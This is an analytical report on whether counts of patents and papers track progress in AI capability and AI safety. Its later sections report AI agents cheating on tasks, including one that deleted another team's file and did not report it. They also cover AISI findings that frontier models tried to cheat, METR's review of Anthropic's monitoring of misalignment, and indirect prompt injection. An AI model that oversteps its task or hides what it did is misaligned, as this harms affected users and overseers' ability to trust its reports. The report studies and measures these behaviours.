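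For nine of the 30 technologies, the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two. The sample is also small, so a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.90. The measured rates for 3D printing and fuel cells are uncertain too, since each has only five data points.

Changes in patenting can also distort the estimates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which applied earlier versions of the method to corn, used one set of patents filed up to 2005 and another that ran to 2013, because patenting practices had changed between those years.

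### Would it work for AI?

Researchers have applied the method to AI only indirectly. The 1,757 groups cover almost the entire American patent system, so they include AI inventions, but the data stop in 2015, before large language models existed. Nobody seems to have checked the estimates against measured progress in AI.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, the 20 technology groups with the fastest estimated improvement are all software. That may be correct, but none of the 30 technologies used to test the method is software, and measured rates for software are rare. The closest technology in the sample is electronic computation, for which the patent-based rate is three times the measured rate. At the measured rate, computers became 39% faster each year, while the patent-based rate implies that their speed almost tripled each year.

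The method also assumes that patents record most of the connections between inventions, which seems to be untrue of software. AI researchers learn mainly from papers and shared code. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, but researchers cite the 2017 paper in which Google described it. A company that built on the paper and kept its improvements secret would add nothing to the patent network, however large the improvements were.

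AI performance is also harder to define. Transistors per chip can keep doubling, but most AI benchmark scores have a ceiling. An analyst comparing patents with AI performance would do better to use a measure without a ceiling, such as the number of tasks a system completes per dollar.

Even if the method worked for AI, it could show only whether AI was improving faster than other technologies. The score is relative, like a percentile rank for papers, so the estimated rates would not change if every technology began to improve twice as fast.

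## Do publication measures track what AI systems can do?

The patent researchers could test their formula because engineers had measured how fast 30 technologies improved. Testing whether a count of AI papers tracks what AI systems can do also requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from publications. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has one called the time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For example, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a programmer four hours has a time horizon of four hours.

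### Doubling times compared

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Paper counts grow far more slowly.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in the AI Index | 2023 to 2024 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| Papers listed in cs.AI | January 2022 to November 2025 | 47% | 22 months |
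| Time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | about 230% | 7 months |
| Time horizon | latest estimate, November 2026 | about 900% | 3.6 months |

The periods differ, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that have become harder over the years, which can itself shift the trend.

A bigger problem is that the table compares a flow with a level. A paper count measures how many papers appear in a year, while the time horizon measures what a system can do at a given moment. Suppose the time horizon doubles with every 50,000 AI papers published. If the field published a steady 100,000 papers a year, the time horizon would double every six months. So the slow growth of paper counts is not evidence that they fail to track AI capability.

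If papers did work like that, the number of doublings per year should rise in proportion to the number of papers. The rate of doubling has itself roughly doubled, from about 1.7 a year between 2019 and 2025 to about 3.3 now. Whether paper growth matches this depends on the count and period chosen, so a single match is weak evidence. arXiv submissions roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, but cs.AI papers more than quadrupled between January 2022 and November 2025, and the AI Index count was growing by only a few percent a year.

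The doubling time of a capability also depends on its units. A model that raises its test score from 45% to 90% can never double its score again, but its error rate, which has fallen from 55% to 10%, can keep halving. According to METR's survey of discovery rates, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013. That is only a percent or two of its rating, but since 400 points correspond to ten-to-one odds, it doubles Stockfish's odds against a fixed opponent every 2.4 years.

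### One formula for papers and benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to explain papers, patents and benchmark scores with a single formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output in a given year, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas production function and use it to model whole industries. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when computing power rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

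Douglas and Verstyuk based α on capital's share of income rather than fitting it to the AI data. In economic theory, each input in a competitive market earns a share of income equal to its exponent. Pay and benefits make up about 80% of the value added by American research and development firms, which leaves 20% for capital. They therefore set α at 0.20, compared with about 0.45 for the American economy as a whole.

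Papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. The formula gives the same five-to-one ratio. If computing power doubles and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%, so computing power must double five times for output to double once.

However, the number of researchers, which Douglas and Verstyuk measure by how many Americans work as computer scientists or systems analysts, has grown a great deal over five decades. If it grew by 3% a year (an invented figure), output would double every 7.4 years under the formula, instead of every ten. This may be why papers and patents mostly exceed the predictions in the earlier decades and usually fall short of them in the last one.

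The table shows how well the formula fits each measure. R² is the share of the variation in a series that the formula accounts for.

| Measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of many AI benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language-modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image-recognition benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

The benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, three to four times as fast as papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power has grown, although their formula assumes that it stayed constant. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing power used to train milestone models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. With α at 0.20, that rate would double output every 2.5 years, which matches the benchmarks but, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge, not the papers.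 So the growth in papers did not speed up when computing power and AI performance did.

Their index of AI benchmarks also partly depends on publication volume. It combines 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, gives more weight to those with more contributions, and rises both when researchers introduce a new benchmark and when somebody beats an old record. Some of its growth could therefore come from more researchers publishing more benchmarks. A fixed test or the time horizon is a safer comparison.

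### Why rising series correlate

An R² of 0.73 or 0.88 sounds like strong evidence that the formula captures something about research. But almost any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will fit each other well. Write the logarithms of two unrelated series as

x(t) = a + g·t + u(t)

y(t) = b + h·t + v(t)

where g and h are constant growth rates and u and v are independent random deviations. If there were no deviations, the correlation between x and y would be exactly 1, because both are straight lines. With deviations, the expected value of R² over T years is roughly

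R² = 1 / [(1 + σᵤ²/(g²V)) × (1 + σᵥ²/(h²V))], where V = (T² − 1)/12

V measures how widely the years are spread, and σᵤ and σᵥ are the typical sizes of the deviations. Suppose that papers grow by 9% a year with deviations of 10%, that a benchmark measure grows by 25% a year with deviations of 30%, and that the two are unrelated except that both grow over the same years. Over 14 years, V is 16.25 and R² is about 0.85, which is higher than the fit for the benchmark index.

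Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge part of this, noting that a few decades of yearly data are a small sample when each year resembles the last. Their fit is still somewhat better evidence than a plain correlation, because they fixed α in advance and adjusted only the height of each curve, so a wrong growth rate would have produced a bad fit.

To find out whether papers really track capability, an analyst would remove the trends and compare yearly changes:

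Δ ln(performance in year t) = c + β × Δ ln(papers in year t − k) + error

Here Δ is the change from the previous year, c is the usual rate of improvement and k is a delay. If β is clearly above zero, performance improves unusually fast k years after the number of papers grows unusually fast. The analyst should also try negative values of k, where performance improves first, because capability can drive the paper count. A new model often leads to hundreds of papers about it, and AI tools now help to write papers. The whole paper series has to come from one edition of one database, or a change of sources will look like a sudden increase in research.

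There are too few years of data to test reliably whether publication measures track AI capabilities. Fourteen yearly observations give 13 year-to-year changes, and with 13 changes a correlation below about 0.55 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 84 changes. Monthly data would supply that many in seven years, but monthly paper counts are noisy and companies release models at irregular intervals. Even with enough data, a correlation near zero would not rule out that research improves capabilities gradually over many years.

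The doubling time of METR's time horizon has recently fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, while Contaldi found no new acceleration in cs.AI or cs.CL paper counts in 2026. This is a single observation, but it is evidence against using the growth of AI papers to detect a speed-up in AI progress.

### Research productivity

The relation between papers and progress may be changing. Economists have worried for years that research productivity, which is progress divided by research effort, is falling. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that, across many technologies, each unit of innovation takes more and more research.

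In a sample of 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences, the number of authors and the number of references per paper both rose between 1983 and 2023. One explanation is that researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new. The trends are only weak evidence for this explanation, because reference lists have lengthened across the sciences, and universities that reward long publication lists give researchers a reason to share authorship.

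A preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues covers 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. According to Popular AI's description of the preprint in *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), breakthroughs can draw so much attention to the winning approach that ideas become less diverse. That could make later breakthroughs harder to find, but it doesn't mean that AI systems are already improving more slowly.

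Measuring productivity directly requires a figure for effort, and the number of papers is a tempting choice because the data are free. The trouble comes when papers multiply faster than the work behind them. In this invented example, performance improves by 40% a year at both dates:

| | Earlier year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance | 40% | 40% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
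| Papers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Improvement per 1,000 researchers | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Improvement per 1,000 papers | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Productivity fell by half, but the paper-based figure shows a fall of two-thirds. The paper-based figure understates productivity growth by the growth rate of papers per researcher. AI writing tools make this error larger. If they let a team do research twice as fast and publish four times as many papers, the paper-based figure will show the team's productivity falling by half, even though it has doubled.

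Using papers to measure *progress* produces the opposite error. In the example, papers per researcher rose from 1 to 1.5, so ideas would seem to have become easier to find.

Paper counts can also understate effort, because they leave out computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Effort measured in chips grew much faster than effort measured in papers, so an analyst who ignores chips will overstate productivity. The two errors work in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel.

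The choice of paper count alone can change the answer enormously. A common summary of research productivity is the ratio

r = growth rate of performance / growth rate of research effort

The parameter r is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of effort. If AI systems become twice as efficient every year, their continuous growth rate is 0.693. Measuring effort by papers in cs.AI, which grew at a continuous rate of 0.382, gives r = 1.8. Measuring it by the AI Index publication count, at its 2024 growth rate of 0.061, gives r = 11. The same performance data can therefore suggest that progress is fairly hard or almost effortless, depending on which publication count is used.

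The most informative recent estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which doesn't use papers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave METR unusual access to its internal work for the assessment. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing research and development, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

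This is an estimate of the speed of progress, so it doesn't settle whether productivity rose. If Anthropic's combined staff, computing power and AI labour also doubled, each unit of effort produced as much as before. But a doubling in the speed of progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI research is running out of ideas, at least for now. It would also be hard to detect by counting papers.

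### What leading laboratories do not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Anything that would help a competitor is likely to be a real advance, so redacting for this reason removes what someone measuring progress would most want to count.

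Companies have always kept some secrets, so secrecy affects publication trends only if the amount they keep secret changes. Some evidence suggests it has grown. In Stanford HAI's data, companies have a growing share of notable models but fewer of the most-cited papers. They also disclose less about how they train their models. However, the drop in highly cited industry papers could have other causes, such as more competition from universities in China.

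Public efficiency contests are another source of evidence. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. In another contest, they train a program to recognise small images with 94% accuracy. METR included both contests in its survey of discoveries, among seven public records of algorithmic efficiency. It found no clear acceleration in any of the seven by August 2026, although AI systems had contributed to these two. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding such improvements faster and keeping them private.

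That would explain how the public record could be flat while speed doubled inside Anthropic. But old competitions may have little room left for improvement, and a company's overall progress depends on much more than the techniques that speed up a small model.

Companies can also limit how much AI helps outsiders with AI research. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at tasks such as building systems to train frontier language models. An academic who studies number theory may get more help from the model than one who studies pretraining. This could partly explain why AI tools sped up publication in mathematics before they visibly did so in AI research.

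### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the best field for comparing papers with results, because a problem is usually either solved or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), notes that they fall into 372 "result families" in 17 fields, an average of 1.94 papers per result. This ratio is usually hard to measure, but here it can be calculated from published counts.

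The number of papers per result depends on what counts as a result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, gives 3.1 papers per result. Some of the extra papers are supporting work. For example, the model's proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions takes 62 pages and relies on new theorems from two other manuscripts.

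The release barely affects the usual paper counts. OpenAI put the manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so arXiv's total doesn't include them unless somebody also submits them there. Under arXiv's cap of two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit all 722. Even if they had all appeared on arXiv, they would have made up 1.7% of October's submissions. One manuscript shows that the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A paper count gives this result the same weight as a routine exercise, although mathematicians had failed for more than a century to prove anything of the kind.

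Counting results is better, but the count depends on how many problems are tried. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000, so 372 results amount to a success rate of 9.3%. At that rate, the same model would have produced 744 results from 8,000 problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, so a large company could easily double the number of attempts. The success rate on a fixed set of problems is therefore a better measure of capability than the number of successes. But the rate also depends on which problems are chosen. OpenAI's previous announcement had a success rate of 45%, and the drop to 9.3% does not show that its models became worse.

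Effort per result matters too. A result that takes a model three hours is stronger evidence of capability than the same result from months of work by a large team of people and machines, but neither the papers nor the theorems show how much effort was needed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt.

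Some mathematicians object to treating the manuscripts as progress. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their work. They think a flood of dense proofs will use up people's limited attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic, but he too expects the practical benefits to come if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas.

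This is a good objection to using the manuscripts to measure how far human mathematics has advanced, but a weak one to using them to measure AI capability. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. These proofs show what the model can do even if nobody reads them.

### Counting solved problems

A count of solved mathematics problems, published in December 2026, avoids most of the faults of counting papers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. It found that 32 were solved in six months, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined and compares with a previous record of four in a whole year.

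The method still uses the literature, but only to rank problems by importance. New papers on a conjecture can raise its rank, but they add to the number of solved problems only if one of them solves it. The count excludes trivial results because hardly anyone had mentioned the questions they answer. It includes both human and AI solutions, so it can be compared with counts from earlier decades.

Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance. Problems from large fields get more of them, just as papers from large fields get more raw citations, and a famous name attracts passing references. The ranking should also use only papers from before the period it tests, because newly solved problems get a burst of attention. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues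 report that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. The two rankings aren't fully independent, because the language models learned which problems are important from the same literature, but both show that the solved problems include many that mathematicians cared about.

Survivorship is a more serious concern. Once a problem was solved in 1995, authors had less reason to discuss it as open, so a list made in 2026 may leave it out and make past progress look slower than it was. A fair comparison would rebuild the top 100 for each earlier year. Still, survivorship is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year. Even if the list missed nine out of ten earlier solutions, the rate would have risen about sevenfold.

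Dates can also mislead. Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone noticing. The count therefore includes old solutions as well as new ones. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 100 most-discussed problems.

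When solving one problem also solves another, counting both can inflate the total. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, so it implies what OpenAI's model had proved about that function six weeks earlier. A list with separate entries for the weaker and stronger statements would record two solutions.

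The choice of list matters even more. In August, METR looked at five well-known collections, including David Hilbert's problems from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI had helped solve only three problems from all five in 2026, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics had risen from 377 in January to 743 in July. A conclusion from these figures that AI was producing papers but few important results would have been out of date within months. Lists of a few very hard problems stay unchanged for years and then change suddenly, so they are poor at detecting the early part of a change.

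Counts of reported security flaws in software show how much the weighting can matter. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39. Across all software, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10%. Attacks can come long after a report, so the gap may narrow. The count of all reported flaws still reflected a real new ability of AI systems, and a count of mathematics papers would too, though neither shows how much the discoveries matter.

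Publicity creates a different bias. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, argues that listing open problems makes them targets, because anybody can paste one into an AI system and ask for a solution. Companies also want to announce that they have solved famous problems. The top 100 have probably received far more computing power than the thousands of questions that mathematicians run into every week, so the count may overstate how much AI has sped up mathematics in general. The count is still good evidence of what the systems can do when somebody makes a serious attempt.

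The count will also become less useful as problems are solved, as happens with benchmarks. If AI systems solved half of the remaining problems every six months, starting from the current 68, the next three counts would be 34, 17 and eight or nine. The count would fall even though the success rate stayed the same, and the last problems left would probably be the hardest. Adding newly posed problems would replenish the list, but a problem posed last year has had little time to collect mentions.

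## Measuring progress in AI safety by its publications

People often measure progress in AI safety by counting papers, because they can't count solved problems as they can in mathematics. Researchers don't agree on what the field covers, let alone on when somebody has solved one of its problems.

### What counts as a safety paper

arXiv has no category for AI safety, so any count of safety papers depends on how safety is defined. ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a broad definition that covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. CSET staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO trained a classifier to imitate their judgement.

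*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a narrower definition that matches the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. The study used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic.

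| Topic | ETO | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | Safety | Safety for highly capable models, otherwise reliability |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | Safety | Safety for highly capable models, otherwise reliability |
| Fairness and bias | Safety, except purely theoretical work | Usually ethics |
| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Ethics |

Content moderation is harder to classify. ETO excludes research that uses AI to fix problems that would exist without AI, which probably rules out research on detecting hate speech on a social network. Research on filtering a chatbot's own answers should count as safety research under both definitions.

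Silva's totals can be recombined to see how much the boundary matters:

| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's definition without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| Silva's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| With fairness and discrimination added | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| With privacy and surveillance added too | 4,936 | 7.1% |
| With all of AI ethics added | 6,408 | 9.2% |

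The definition of AI safety affects the growth rate even more than the total. Under Silva's definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. With ethics included, they rose from 352 to 2,495, or sevenfold. Fairness and privacy were already established topics in 2020, when the narrower field had very few papers.

### Growth in number and growth in share

ETO has published its count several times:

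| Period | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | not given | about 3% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024, and the second from its 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third follows from the country tables in ETO's Research Almanac. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American articles as 21% of the safety total. ETO also lists 459,932 Chinese articles as 25% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million AI articles.

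The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real. Going by the published percentages, American authors contributed to about 13,500 safety articles in 2018–2023 but only 11,829 in 2019–2024. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, a year with more papers, so the American total should have risen. ETO's data or methods must have changed between the two editions.

Safety's share of AI papers grows only if safety papers increase faster than AI papers as a whole. Safety articles grew by a factor of 4.15 from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole more than doubled in those years, so safety's share of a year's papers can't have risen by more than a factor of about 2.1. The table doesn't show even that increase, because ETO pools six years of papers and rounds the share to a whole percentage.

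AI ethics is a clearer example of a field whose paper count grew much faster than its share. In Silva's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, almost a fourfold increase, while their share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025, so there would have been 923 ethics papers that year if the share had stayed the same. About 600 of the 895 additional papers therefore reflect the growth of the conferences rather than a larger share for ethics.

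The count measures how much safety research people are publishing, while the share measures how researchers divide their attention. The 30,000 safety articles are a lot of research by most standards, though they made up only 2% of a huge literature. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* treated that 2% as a sign of little research.

Safety's share of AI publications is also a poor guide to whether safety is keeping up with capability. If agricultural scientists publish 10,000 papers on using AI to recognise crop diseases, the share falls even though AI has not become more dangerous.

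More recent counts cover only leading conferences. Silva found that safety rose from 1.5% of papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers three of the same conferences, counted nine safety papers (0.3%) in 2019 and 999 (8.3%) in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

These shares are much higher than ETO's, even though ETO defines safety more broadly. Most of the difference seems to come from the years covered. Silva's figures for 2020 to 2024 combined give a share of only 1.8%. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has clearly risen since 2023, but ETO's data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the same happened in the wider literature.

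### Safety papers by company

ETO also counts safety articles with at least one author from a given company:

| Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's top ten, while the German engineering company Bosch is eighth with 93 articles. ETO's definition of safety research helps explain this, because it includes work such as testing whether a car's cameras still work in fog.

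The narrower conference count includes 107 papers with an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. DeepMind's total falls to 42 if only papers led by its own researchers count. By that measure, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, comes first with 48.

Both counts miss work that companies publish in other forms, such as blog posts and system cards (documents that describe how a developer tested a model before release). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, does not count toward the company's total at any conference. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about it. It presents Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and includes evaluations of the company's internal monitoring.

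The published record may also be more favourable than the unpublished one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's internal version for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

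Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, so whether those papers show progress in safety depends on what the benchmarks measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

Their test has three steps:

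1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They combined each model's scores into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

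The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
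|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
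| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this standard TruthfulQA is as much a capability test as they are. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability.

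This can happen with the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. It averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second model's better score comes entirely from its higher accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the error in confidence.

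One objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A medical chatbot that gives fewer false answers is safer, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues reply that such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't fix. That is a sensible argument about priorities, but the improvement is still a real gain in safety.

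The study also compares different models, while many papers test a new method on a single model. If a team raises a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, the correlation across other models is no reason to dismiss the result. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can isolate a safety gain, but warn that later researchers often drop this precaution. Readers have to check whether each paper took it, because they can't tell from the number of papers.

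When models differ in capability, an analyst can subtract the safety gain that the difference predicts. Suppose each extra point of capability usually comes with three extra points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains two points of capability and seven on the benchmark, six of the seven are predicted by capability, and only one is evidence of separate progress in safety.

Defenders of alignment research could also say that MT-Bench doesn't test whether a model will pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations, which is what worries them. Ren and colleagues agree that current benchmarks fail to capture this. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using MT-Bench to measure alignment, but much weaker evidence against studying alignment.

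The individual correlations are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low, but with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 68%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the test as training methods change.

Ren and colleagues also describe how capability research gets labeled as safety research. A well-known safety team may have written it, a company may want good publicity, or a researcher may hope to appeal to a funder. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts will tend to count these papers as safety research.

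### Measuring behaviour directly

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

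Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Nobody could have worked out these rates from publications. Google DeepMind has more conference safety papers than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its best model cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's best models. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and a company's total paper count can't explain differences among its own models.

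The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Small differences in cheating rates may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

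These results would need to pass Ren's test too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%, but the drop may be partly due to models becoming more capable. If so, the trend would be poor evidence that any particular safety technique works, though users would still be better off with the newer model.

A lower cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warned that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant. If the rate fell from 4% to 1% while the average damage per incident rose tenfold, total damage over the same number of runs would be 2.5 times as high. AISI's cheating rates are lower bounds because the language model it uses to find cheating may miss some cases.

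METR's review of Anthropic covers a broader question, the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report.

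If the risk is low because AI models have limited capabilities, it could rise as models improve, even if researchers published twice as many safety papers every year. More papers can also indicate more problems. About 21% of the safety papers in Silva's data involve attacks on AI systems, and a paper reporting a successful new attack adds to the count by exposing a weakness.

### What the counts are good for

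Counting safety papers is still an easy way to see who works on safety and who funds it. In ETO's data, safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles but only 1.5% of Chinese ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. The field has also spread beyond specialist organisations. Safety groups and funders on the study's list were involved in five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked.

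Counts can also reveal neglected topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in that study, only nine were about control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming (AI systems that hide their aims), dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined. But each paper has only one main topic in Silva's data, so a study of attacks that extract advice on biological weapons may count as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) rather than biological risk.

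Silva's main concern is racial harm. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities, partly because the definition of safety usually assigns social bias to ethics. Silva therefore also checked 254 papers focused on race, whatever class they were in, and found that only three described the harm in the language of safety. This is good evidence that safety researchers and people who study racial harm work largely separately, though it doesn't show that racial harm goes unstudied.

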